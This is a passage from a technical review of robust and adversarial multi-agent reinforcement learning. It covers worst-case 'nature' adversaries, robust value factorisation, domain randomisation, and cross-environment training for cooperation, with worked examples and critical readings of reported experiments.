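Neither explanation accounts for the poor result in keep-away without noise. At λ = 0, the only possible reward is the true one, so a robust agent should behave like an ordinary agent. Caution therefore doesn't explain the loss of almost 12 steps. The robust agent did twice as well with a little noise as with none. According to a passage that another reviewer quotes from the submitted version, the nature network makes errors when it selects rewards. That reviewer pointed out that nobody knows in advance how noisy the rewards in a new environment will be, so it is hard to tell when the method is worth using.

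In the other games, robust training reduced performance without noise only slightly or not at all. In physical deception, the agents' noise-free success rate against a MADDPG adversary fell from 87% to 83%, and in cooperative navigation it stayed almost perfect. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) later reported several cases in which robust training even improved a team's performance in the training environment.

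### What the appendix offers for transitions

The appendix to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* derives an update for a nature that controls the transition kernel. The kernel P_θ has adjustable parameters θ, and the gradient of agent i's return with respect to them is the average, over the states and joint actions that occur in play, of

γ · ∇ log P_θ(s′ | s, **a**) · Vᵢ(s′)

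Nature descends this gradient to harm agent i, which makes transitions to low-value states more likely. Unlike the reward update, this update needs the agent's value function. It also needs different data, because a nature network can replace the reward in a stored record, but the next state in that record still comes from the unperturbed simulator.

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the known kernel with a learned perturbation, in proportions 1 − μ and μ. If nature can choose any perturbation, this is Jiao and Li's contamination set with σ = μ, which only makes the agents give future rewards less weight. A network that can represent only certain perturbations might make the agents cautious in more specific ways, but they did not test this version.

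All agents also share a single transition model, although each has its own reward adversary. The paper describes this shared nature as playing against all agents at once. That is impossible in the queue, because the router and the service provider are harmed by opposite errors. The appendix gives the gradient for each agent's return but no rule for combining gradients that point in opposite directions.

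### Why training is harder with several agents

In single-agent adversarial training, the agent and its adversary play a zero-sum game, so the target is well defined, though neural networks may fail to reach it. With two agents, each facing its own adversarial nature, there are four learners. Each agent's interests are opposed to those of its own nature, but the two agents' interests may conflict or overlap. The four learners therefore play a general-sum game, for which no general convergence guarantee exists.

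Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler algorithm without neural networks, but only under strong conditions. In every one-round game that arises during learning, the equilibrium must either give every agent its best possible payoff or ensure that each agent gains when the other deviates. In the crossroads game, the equilibrium in which one driver goes and the other waits meets neither requirement. The waiting driver gets 0 instead of the maximum of 1, and if that driver deviates and goes too, the first driver's payoff falls from 1 to −10. The equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random also meets neither requirement. Zhang and colleagues call the conditions restrictive and the theorem a proof of concept.

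Using neural networks adds practical problems. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, by Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), explains that a small change in an adversary's strategy can cause a large change in the agent's best reply. This instability is probably worse when several agents adjust their policies at the same time. *HARL-A* (2025), a software framework for training opposing teams, gives each team its own critic. If one critic learned from the rewards of two teams with opposite interests, the rewards would cancel and its estimate would tend to zero whichever team was winning. Neither team would then learn which actions were better than expected.

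An adversary must also leave the agents a task they can complete. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) studies methods that reward agents for exposing flaws in one another's policies. In a cooperative game, the easiest way for an agent to earn this reward is to sabotage the shared task, and then nobody learns anything useful. The paper's method excludes pure sabotage by requiring each agent's policy to be the best reply to some possible partner. The same problem can arise when the adversary controls the environment, for example if it makes the wind so strong that every drone crashes and the pilots learn nothing.

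### Making policies less sensitive

Bukharin and colleagues avoid an adversary that controls the whole environment. Their method, ERNIE, trains each agent to act similarly when its observations change slightly. For agent i with observation o, it adds the penalty

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( πᵢ(o + δ), πᵢ(o) )

where δ is a small change to the observation, ε is its maximum size, and D measures how much the agent's choice of action changes. This technique is adversarial regularisation. The adversary looks for the small change with the largest effect on the policy, and training then reduces that effect.

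To stabilise training, ERNIE treats the policy as the leader in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. The algorithm finds δ by taking a few gradient steps, and its policy updates account for how those steps would change with the policy, instead of treating δ as fixed.

The robustness theorem in the paper covers only errors in observations. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy's action probabilities change by at most L, in total absolute difference, per unit of change in the observation. Observation errors of up to ε then change the policy's value by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ)². Bukharin and colleagues leave changes in the transition kernel to future work. They expect ERNIE to help with these changes because different dynamics lead to unfamiliar situations, and a smooth policy should react to these much as it does to similar familiar ones.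 This helps only if the actions that worked in the familiar situations still work under the new dynamics.

They tested this with four traffic-light controllers on a two-by-two grid of junctions, changing the cars' speed only after training. The table shows average rewards over five runs for COMA, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, with and without ERNIE. Values closer to zero are better.

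| Method | Training conditions | Cars at 30 m/s | Strong observation noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMA | −93.97 | −108.45 | −113.24 |
| COMA with ERNIE | −78.39 | −91.73 | −102.45 |

ERNIE's advantage over ordinary COMA was 16.7 at the changed speed, but it was already 15.6 under training conditions. When the speed changed, performance fell by 14.5 for ordinary COMA and 13.3 for the regularised version. ERNIE thus produced better controllers overall but made them only slightly less sensitive to the cars' speed. Strong observation noise, the kind of change that the theorem covers, reduced performance more for the regularised controllers than for the ordinary ones (24.1 against 19.3).

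Bukharin and colleagues also copied the trained controllers onto larger grids, where ERNIE's benefit depended heavily on the underlying algorithm. With QCOMBO, another multi-agent algorithm, ERNIE improved the reward from −402 to −217 on a four-by-four grid and from −321 to −153 on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, it made the results slightly worse on both grids.

A large comparison, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not carry over to others. For example, a policy that tolerates noise in every agent's actions may fail when a single agent has noisy observations. The study also found that tuning alone, such as adjusting the critic's learning rate, substantially improves robustness, even for methods designed to be robust. Comparison with a poorly tuned baseline can therefore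 exaggerate the benefit of training against an adversary.

### A nature that chooses the day's packages

Later methods let the adversary change the environment itself. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu et al., 2025) applies this idea to simulated Amazon warehouses where robots carry packages to chutes. Each destination has its own agent, which decides how many more chutes the destination needs. If a destination has too few, its packages recirculate. The agents maximise their total reward, so the obvious goal for nature is to minimise it.

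The number of packages for each destination and their arrival times are uncertain. Nature chooses among arrival patterns estimated from past data. Liu and colleagues first train a network to predict the immediate reward under each pattern, given the state and the joint action. They then freeze the network and train the agents against whichever pattern it predicts will give the lowest reward. The agents therefore face a fixed rule instead of an opponent that learns alongside them.

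The smaller simulation has 20 destinations, 10 chutes and nine arrival patterns.

| Training method | Packages that went round again |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.16% |
| Random pattern at each step | 1.56% |
| Predicted worst pattern | 0.56% |
| Worst pattern found by trying all nine | 0.55% |
| Separate policy for each pattern | 0.53% |

Training on the predicted worst pattern did much better than training on random ones, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Policies trained this way did only 0.03 percentage points worse than policies that specialised in a single pattern. The predictor cut training time from at least 2,900 seconds to under 300.

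In a larger simulation with 120 destinations, 187 chutes and 21 patterns, the robust policy reduced the share of packages that went round again by 80%. This comparison is less informative because the ordinary policy had trained only on data from one year, while the robust policy had trained on patterns from several. In both simulations, nature picks the pattern with the lowest immediate reward, even if another would cause more congestion later.

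### A drone, a robot arm and a learned wind

In a more recent study, *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues, 2026), the adversary controls the physics directly. The study trains a simulated drone and a ship-mounted robot arm to meet in mid-air, while a third network controls the wind, which pushes the drone and raises waves that move the ship and the arm. The drone and the arm share a critic, and the wind network has its own, as in *HARL-A*. The wind network receives the negative of the team's reward, plus extra terms such as a bonus for a crash, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

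Training begins with the drone alone, then adds the arm, the wind and finally the waves. To keep the task solvable, the target is for the wind to defeat the team in about 30% of episodes. The program reduces the turbulence by 5% when the wind wins more than 40% of episodes, and raises it by 5% when the wind wins less than 20%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with domain randomisation, in which the wind was random, using ten training runs for each. They tested every policy in random wind for 10,000 episodes per condition. The table gives median success rates. Sea states above 5 are rougher than the conditions intended for training.

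| Sea state | Trained against a learned wind | Trained with random wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no wind) | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 7 | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 45.9% |

Adversarial training and domain randomisation did about equally well up to sea state 7, but the adversarially trained teams were about 14 percentage points ahead in the roughest conditions. They did no worse in calm weather, although they took a few seconds longer to land and ran out of time slightly more often. If anything, the test favoured domain randomisation, because those teams had trained with the same type of random wind. Teams trained only at sea state 4 succeeded in 81.9% of episodes without wind, so unfamiliar dynamics can cause failures even when they are easier.

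The two methods also differed in how they set the strength of the turbulence. The program adjusted it automatically in adversarial training but kept it fixed within each stage of domain randomisation. The advantage in rough seas may therefore come partly from better-chosen difficulty rather than from the learned wind. Applying the same automatic adjustment to random wind would separate the two effects.

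## A cooperative team that must act on partial information

Agents that share one reward can plan for one worst case, so they avoid the conflict between the router and the service provider. Their main difficulty is coordination. Team members often see different things and cannot communicate while they act, so each must choose its part of a joint plan alone.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, by Chengrui Qu, Christopher Yeh and colleagues, adapts a popular family of team-learning methods to uncertain transition kernels. In these methods, each agent maximises its own value function, which is harder to arrange when the values are worst-case.

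### One reward and many partial views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a Markov game in which all agents share a common reward and agent i receives an observation oᵢ at each step instead of the state. The agent's policy depends on its history hᵢ, the record of its own observations and actions. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes the problem as significantly harder than its single-agent version, because each agent has only local information for decisions that affect the whole team.

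Qu and colleagues assume that the agents' observations together determine the state. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) calls this special case a Dec-MDP. In a heated building, for example, each controller may measure the temperature of only its own zone, so finding the temperature of every zone requires combining all the controllers' measurements.

For years, research on these models rarely addressed environment uncertainty. As late as 2014, *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* noted that the vast majority of work assumed that all agents know the model. One exception, by Jun-Young Kwak and colleagues in 2010, handled an uncertain model by letting the agents communicate occasionally as they acted, whereas Qu's method uses no communication.

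### Splitting the team's value

During centralised training, value factorisation learns a joint value Q_tot(**h**, **a**), the expected total reward if the team takes joint action **a** after joint history **h** and acts optimally from then on. It also learns an individual value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each agent. During execution, each agent takes the action that maximises its own Qᵢ.

This works if the agents' separate choices together maximise Q_tot, a requirement known as the individual-global-max (IGM) condition. The condition also reduces the computation needed for training, because five agents with ten actions each can find the best joint action by comparing 50 individual values instead of 100,000 joint ones.

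Three methods enforce the condition in different ways:

- VDN (value-decomposition networks) makes Q_tot the sum of the individual values.
- QMIX combines them with a neural network in which raising an individual value never lowers Q_tot.
- QTRAN learns Q_tot without such a restriction. The sum of the individual values, plus a correction for the history, must equal Q_tot at the agents' preferred joint action and be at least as high everywhere else.

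### Two trucks and two risky roads

A made-up example, not from the paper, shows how worst-case values can break the IGM condition. Two drivers are taking the same medicine to a village from separate depots and cannot contact each other. Each can take the mountain road, the river road or the slow main road. An early delivery by the mountain or river road is worth 10, and a late one by the main road is worth 4. A second delivery adds nothing. Either snow has closed the mountain road or a flood has closed the river road, but the drivers don't know which.

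Factorisation works in each environment separately. Let each truck's individual value be the value of its own delivery. In snow, this value is 0 for the mountain road, 10 for the river road and 4 for the main road. The team's value is the larger of the two trucks' values, which QMIX can represent. Both trucks choose the river road, and the team gets 10.

Suppose each truck plans for its own worst case. The mountain and river roads are then each worth 0, so both trucks take the main road and the team gets 4. But if one truck takes the mountain road and the other takes the river road, one of them is certain to arrive early. The table shows the team's worst-case value for each joint action.

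| | Truck 2: mountain | Truck 2: river | Truck 2: main |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck 1: mountain | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Truck 1: river | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Truck 1: main | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A truck on the mountain road plans for snow, and a truck on the river road plans for a flood. Because they plan for different worst cases, the team loses 6. The trucks should plan together for the same worst case.

The trucks still have to coordinate, because the table contains two equally good plans. If both trucks use copies of the same network and see the same things, they choose the same road, which may be closed. If each tosses a coin between the two risky roads, both take the closed one a quarter of the time, and the team averages 7.5. Centralised training can avoid this by deciding in advance which truck takes which road.

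### The robust condition and when it holds

Qu and colleagues call their requirement distributionally robust IGM, or DrIGM. The actions that maximise the agents' robust individual values must together maximise the team's worst-case value.

They propose taking the joint action **ā** with the highest worst-case value, finding the kernel that is worst for **ā**, and giving every agent its ordinary individual values under that kernel. Their main theorem states that these values satisfy DrIGM if individual values satisfying IGM exist for every kernel in the uncertainty set.

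The truck example shows that the theorem is too general as printed. Let **ā** send truck 1 over the mountain and truck 2 along the river. This plan is worth 10 in either environment, so either one counts as its worst case. If we pick snow as the worst case, the river road is better for both trucks, but neither would arrive in a flood. If we pick the flood, the mountain road is better for both.

The proof treats the kernel that is worst for **ā** as if it were also worst for every other joint action. The paper's two-agent example has the same problem. The best worst-case value in that example is 0.7, but the joint actions that look best under its two kernels have worst-case values of 0.6 and 0.4. Qu and colleagues get the right answer by taking the first agent's values from one kernel and the second agent's values from the other.

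Rectangularity removes this gap, provided one picks the right kernel. If transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each joint action, the set contains a kernel that is worst for all joint actions at once, and the theorem holds for that kernel. In the truck example, this kernel closes the mountain road if both trucks take it and the river road if both take that one. Real weather would not depend on the trucks' choices, but this kernel produces exactly the values in the table.

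With these values, truck 1 should prefer the mountain road if truck 2 takes the river road, and the river road if truck 2 takes the mountain road. VDN and QMIX need a ranking of truck 1's actions that holds whatever truck 2 does, so neither can represent the table, although QMIX can factorise the problem without worst-case planning. QTRAN can pick one of the two good plans only if it is at least slightly better than the other.

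A second theorem extends DrIGM to all three methods, but it assumes that every kernel in the set has the structure the method needs. The paper also gives an example of the opposite change, in which VDN cannot represent the values under the nominal kernel but can represent those under the worst one, where all joint actions are equally bad.

Removing QMIX's restriction might help. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui et al., 2025) analyses one-step games in which agents mostly follow their current values while learning. It proves that solutions are unstable when the agents' preferred actions are not the team's best, so learning tends to move away from such solutions. The analysis concerns ordinary values and assumes a single best joint action, which the trucks do not have.

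### What the agents and nature can see

The IGM condition can fail even when the agents know the environment exactly. In *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Jin and Tang (2022) prove that when the state can change without changing what an agent observes, some joint values cannot be correctly split into individual ones. For example, if truck 1's best road depends on a signal that only truck 2 can see, no value function based on truck 1's history is always right.

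The errors also build up during training, because each value estimate relies on later ones. Hong and colleagues therefore first train agents that see the full state, then train agents with local observations to imitate them, so that information is lost only once. The robust theorems do not solve this problem, because they assume that suitable individual values exist.

Under partial observation, a model must also specify what nature can see. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a single agent and nature separate observations, and calls the model one-sided if only nature sees the full state. In Qu's model, nature chooses separately for each joint history and joint action, so it can react to information that no single agent has. The guarantee then covers more environments, but the agents may be more cautious than necessary.

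Nature can also choose again at every step. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies the alternative, a fixed model, for one agent. It assumes a finite set of possible models, for example from experts who disagree, and looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Learning a fixed model from experience would be riskier for a team than for one agent, since agents with different observations could reach different conclusions and choose incompatible actions.

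### Changing the training targets

In ordinary value factorisation, suppose a step gives reward r and leads to joint history **h**′. Training moves Q_tot(**h**, **a**) towards r + γ · Q_tot(**h**′, **ā**′), where **ā**′ combines the agents' individually preferred next actions. The robust versions change only this target:

- Contamination set: r + γ(1 − σ) · Q_tot(**h**′, **ā**′)
- Total variation set: r + γ · [ min(Q_tot(**h**′, **ā**′), α) − σα ]

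Here α is the ceiling on values from the first section, and a second network learns it for each state and joint action. For that section's risky action, the ceiling is 10 at σ = 0.1. The bracket is then 9, 5 or −1 when the next state is worth 10, 6 or 0, and it averages 5.8, as before. A single next state per step can be enough because the stored records include the joint action, so the second network can learn the ceiling from many steps.

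Both targets assume that the worst state in the process is a fail state worth 0, but in the main experiment all rewards are negative, so a state worth 0 would be the best. The targets therefore omit a term proportional to the worst state's value. This term is the same for every joint action, so omitting it does not change which actions are best, but unless the program shifts the rewards, the learned values are too high to serve as a guarantee. The paper's total variation formula also requires α to be at least 0. When values are negative, this requirement would reduce the total variation target to the ordinary one, although the network that Qu and colleagues describe does not restrict α in this way.

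### Heating a building in another climate

The main experiment uses SustainGym, a set of simulated energy systems. Each agent controls the heating of one zone of a building, in five-minute steps over a day. It sees its own zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from sunshine and occupants. The shared reward penalises energy use and departures from the target temperatures.

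Qu and colleagues trained all the teams, robust and ordinary, on the climate of Tucson, Arizona. They tested them in Tucson, Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York, listed from most to least similar to the training conditions. They report that the robust teams consistently did better than the ordinary ones. But they had used Tampa and Honolulu to choose σ, so only El Paso, Seattle and New York were entirely new.

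Two more tests changed the season, first in Tucson and then in New York. The other baseline, GroupDR, is the method Liu, Iloglu and colleagues developed for warehouse chutes. It trained on data from the first five climates. The table shows average scores over five runs. A score of 1 means no penalties, and 0 means a total reward of −9,000.

| Training method | Tucson, new season: VDN | QMIX | QTRAN | New York, new season: VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
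| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

Total variation sets improved the score in all six comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In New York, VDN's gain of 0.187 is about three times its standard error, but the gains for QMIX and QTRAN could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues report an improvement of 10–40% in New York, whereas the improvements in their table range from 4% to 43%.

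Contamination sets helped less and made VDN slightly worse in Tucson. GroupDR beat ordinary training in only one of the six comparisons (VDN in New York), where it matched the best robust version. The choice of factorisation mattered at least as much as robustness. In New York, ordinary QTRAN scored higher than any robust version of VDN or QMIX.

### StarCraft, and a simpler explanation

The second experiment uses a battle from the computer game StarCraft II. Qu and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX with contamination sets, then added random noise to each agent's observations of enemy positions. A small σ significantly raised the win rate under noise, and a large one reduced it.

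The noise changes what the agents see but not how the units move and fight, so this is not a test of environment uncertainty in the usual sense. Even if the noise is counted as a change in the transitions between histories, the test still lies outside a contamination set, because such a set leaves at least a share 1 − σ of the outcomes unchanged and the noise alters practically every sighting of an enemy. The robustness guarantee therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

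A different discount factor might explain why robust training helps. As in Jiao and Li's algorithm, planning for contamination only gives future rewards less weight, so the "robust" StarCraft teams are ordinary VDN and QMIX teams with a discount factor of γ(1 − σ). In the building task, where γ is about 0.997, even σ = 0.01 would shorten the effective planning horizon from 288 steps to about 74. Qu and colleagues suggest that robust training reduces errors from partial observation, which would explain why it sometimes helps even in the training environment, but a shorter horizon could also make learning easier. Ordinary VDN and QMIX with tuned discount factors would be a fairer baseline.

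### Does robustness carry over?

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests cooperative methods on a much larger scale. It covers 18 tasks with robot hands, quadrotor swarms, electricity grids and traffic. For each task, the researchers trained teams with 34 configurations and five random seeds, 3,060 combinations in all. They evaluated each combination in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments. The three training methods, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, are all actor-critic algorithms, so the results do not directly cover value factorisation.

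Of the 27 evaluations, 13 measure performance during a disturbance, 13 measure recovery after it ends, and one has no disturbance. Six of the 13 kinds of disturbance affect observations, six affect actions, and only one affects the environment. For the environment disturbance, the researchers drew 50 settings at random from fixed ranges and recorded the worst result, which is a milder test than letting an adversary choose the settings.

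Even this category mixes different kinds of parameters. Some change the dynamics or the surroundings, such as the maximum acceleration of cars, the demand for electricity and the size of obstacles. Others are reward weights or the length of an episode. In the quadrotor tasks, three of the nine parameters set rewards or penalties for collisions. A poor result in this category therefore doesn't always mean that a team coped badly with different dynamics.

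The paper calls robustness to observation, action and environment disturbances uncorrelated, but its statistical test shows only that correlations between these categories were significantly lower than those within them. Some robustness may therefore carry over from one kind of disturbance to another, but a team that tolerates noisy sensors, like the one in StarCraft, still needs testing under different dynamics.

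Performance without disturbances was a good predictor of performance under changed environment parameters, with a correlation above 0.88. Across the study, however, this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Simply training a better team may be enough for small simulator errors, but not for large ones.

A team that can handle harder obstacles may still fail to recover from a disturbance. In one quadrotor task, a team could still reach its goal when the obstacles were larger and more numerous. But when it started close to the goal with the normal obstacles, as it might after a disturbance, it accelerated too quickly and overshot.

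The study also found that sharing one network among all agents often reduced cooperation and robustness, though it helped in traffic tasks where the agents had similar roles. The two trucks show one way sharing can hurt, since agents with identical networks and identical observations cannot split up.

Tuning alone improved robustness by an average of 35% for the ordinary methods and 66% for ERNIE. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose both the settings and the saved networks partly by their scores under the same disturbances used to measure the gains. A designer who doesn't know what the real environment will be like cannot tune for it in this way.

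## Training across many environments instead of against the worst one

Most applied work uses domain randomisation, in which agents maximise their average return over randomly drawn physical parameters or layouts, rather than their return in the worst case. This is harder with several agents, because agents that trained separately may have learned incompatible behaviours, and an environment's difficulty can depend on which other agents are in it.

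### Average, worst case and regret

Let θ stand for everything the designer varies, such as a friction coefficient or a map, and let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in environment θ. Domain randomisation solves

max over π of E[ V(π; θ) ], with θ drawn from a distribution D

while robust training solves

max over π of min over θ in Θ of V(π; θ)

where Θ is the set of environments to prepare for. The average needs a probability for every environment, and the worst case needs only the set. A third objective, minimax regret, compares each return with the best possible one in the same environment, V\*(θ):

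min over π of max over θ in Θ of [ V\*(θ) − V(π; θ) ]

The three can lead to different choices. Suppose two robots carry crates together at one of three speeds, and the floor is dry 60% of the time, damp 30% and icy 10%.

| Speed | Dry | Damp | Icy | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7.1 | 2 | 2 |
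| Slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The fast speed is best on average, the slow speed is best in the worst case, and the medium speed is best by regret. Slow robots give up most of the return they could earn on ordinary days to gain one point on ice. But the fast speed's advantage on average depends on how the floor conditions are weighted. If the floor is icy 40% of the time, and dry floors are still twice as common as damp ones, the medium speed averages 5.4 and the fast speed 5.2.

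If we add a flooded floor, where every speed earns 0, all three worst cases become 0 and the worst-case objective ranks the speeds equally. The averages all shrink by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Regret on the flooded floor is 0 for every speed, because no speed could have done better. Impossible environments are therefore a serious problem only for worst-case training, although they also waste training time under domain randomisation.

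Real data can make the distribution more believable. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes SimOpt, a 2019 method that adjusts the distribution until simulated trajectories match real ones. Without such data, designers may choose very wide ranges. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), randomisation over wide ranges tends to produce overly conservative policies, which is also the usual complaint about worst-case training. In the single-agent experiments of *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow randomisation often helped, and broader ranges could reduce the gain. Broad ranges did not consistently outperform narrow ones, even when only the broad ranges covered the test conditions.

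Random draws can also miss rare but dangerous sequences of events. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained a four-legged robot with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The robot withstood stronger pushes than one trained without them, but a learned adversary could still make it fail. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out that domain randomisation usually fixes the parameters at the start of an episode, whereas an adversary chooses at every step.

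### One environment, several conventions

Both objectives treat the other agents as given. Teams usually train by self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself or another agent learning alongside it. If a task has several equally good solutions, the partners settle on one of them and have no reason to explore the rest.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a five-by-five grid. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the agents get a reward of 3 when they stand on different green squares. Both green squares are equally far from both agents, so red can go up and blue down, or the reverse. If a red agent that always goes up meets a blue agent from another training run that also always goes up, they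 head for the same square and miss the reward. Researchers measure this failure with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

The usual remedy is to train one agent with a population of different partners. Jha and colleagues instead keep a single partner and vary the environment, a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). If S(π′, π, m) is the team's total reward when policies π′ and π play together in environment m, the two objectives are:

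- Population training: maximise the average of S(π′, π, m) over partners π′, with m fixed
- CEC: maximise the average of S(π, π, m) over environments m

CEC might help with new partners because the rule "red goes up" is useless when the green squares may be to the left and right. Watching where the partner is heading and taking the other square works across layouts, and also with a stranger.

CEC scored 0.931 out of 1 with new partners in the standard layout, which it had not seen during training. An agent that responded perfectly would score 0.955 there, because reaching the squares takes three steps. On 100 new layouts, CEC scored 0.966. Jha and colleagues then made two harder versions of the game. In one, each agent could see only the nine squares around it. In the other, a second pair of goal squares raised the number of good plans from two to four.

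| Version, with new partners | CEC | Population training | Self-play on one layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited view | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Four good plans, standard layout | 0.404 | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| Four good plans, new layouts | 0.446 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

CEC came first every time, but doubling the number of plans cut its score by more than half. Varied layouts seem to reduce the convention problem without removing it. Without a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, CEC never reached a positive reward in Dual Destination.

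### Billions of kitchens, one partner

The main experiment uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. Earlier research mostly used the same five kitchens. Jha and colleagues' generator keeps only the walls of one of these kitchens, then places at least one onion pile, plate pile, pot and delivery point where a cook can reach them. It then adds more objects, places the cooks and rotates some of the kitchens. In the two kitchens with a dividing wall, it puts one cook on each side so the task stays solvable. The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens.

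They compared CEC with three methods that train on a single kitchen: ordinary self-play, a population method called FCP, and E3T, which makes the partner partly random and trains a network to predict its actions. Every method trained for 3 billion steps. In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, CEC averaged 130.5 points and beat all three, although only those three had trained on these kitchens. On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero every time.

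The standard kitchens were more familiar to CEC than this suggests. The generator rejected a kitchen only if its objects were in the same positions as in a standard one, so CEC had trained with the same walls. A method could also score high in cross-play if all its runs happened to learn the same convention, so Jha and colleagues paired agents trained by different methods. They found that CEC cooperated about as well as the population methods. That is impressive for an agent with only one training partner, but weaker than CEC's win in ordinary cross-play.

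The strongest test used 80 people, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. With human partners, CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But participants rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and CEC collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to people even when this lowers the score, and that it may adapt to a human's poor strategy instead of pursuing a better one.

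Training in varied environments with one partner can prepare an agent for new partners, at least in these games. But it doesn't yet replace training for a particular kitchen if only the score matters. After another 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen, CEC did better there with new partners but worse in newly generated kitchens.

A combination of CEC and E3T, which varies both environments and partners, scored only 28.2 on the standard kitchens, although varying both should in principle help further. Jha and colleagues attribute the low score to the extra noise in training and expect the combination to need larger networks and more training time. Even CEC alone was still improving when training stopped.

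The result may also depend on the generator. Jha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Constantin Ruhdorfer and colleagues that also varied Overcooked kitchens but found poor cooperation with new partners. That study's generator could produce impossible kitchens, which might explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly.

CEC doesn't involve environment uncertainty in the sense used so far. The cooks see the whole kitchen, and the rules for moving and cooking never change, so all the kitchens belong to one Markov game with a random starting state. CEC shows that training in varied situations can teach agents to cooperate with strangers, but it doesn't show that those agents can cope with unknown dynamics.

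Randomising the dynamics may not have the same social benefit. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four simulated racing drones together, each with its own network. The drones learned complementary racing lines and almost never collided. But when each drone raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. Geles and colleagues randomised thrust, drag and mass in training, presumably for these drones too. A 10% change in drag hardly affects which racing lines fit together, so the drones could keep the same lines in every training environment.

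### Choosing the environment and the opponent together

An agent trained on environments drawn uniformly at random spends much of its time in ones that are too easy to teach it anything. A curriculum selects environments based on the agent's performance. In a game, the choice also has to depend on the opponent, because an empty arena may be dangerous against an opponent that attacks head-on, and a maze may be dangerous against one that hides.

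MAESTRO was the first method of this kind for two-player games. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, explain the need for it with a table of an agent's regret against three opponents in four environments:

| Opponent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
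| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A curriculum that chose the environment and opponent separately would pick environment 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. The agent's regret for that pair is 0.4, but it has more to learn from facing opponent A in environment 1, where its regret is 0.6.

MAESTRO saves past versions of the agent as opponents. For each opponent π′ it keeps a list Λ(π′) of environments in which the agent's estimated regret was high, and it favours the opponent given by

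argmax over π′ of [ max over θ in Λ(π′) of Regret(θ, π′) ]

With ten opponents and the published settings, the favourite has a 91% chance of being selected and each of the others has a 1% chance. Half the time, the agent then trains in an environment from the chosen opponent's list. Otherwise it plays in a new random environment without learning from the episode, and the program scores that environment and may add it to the list.

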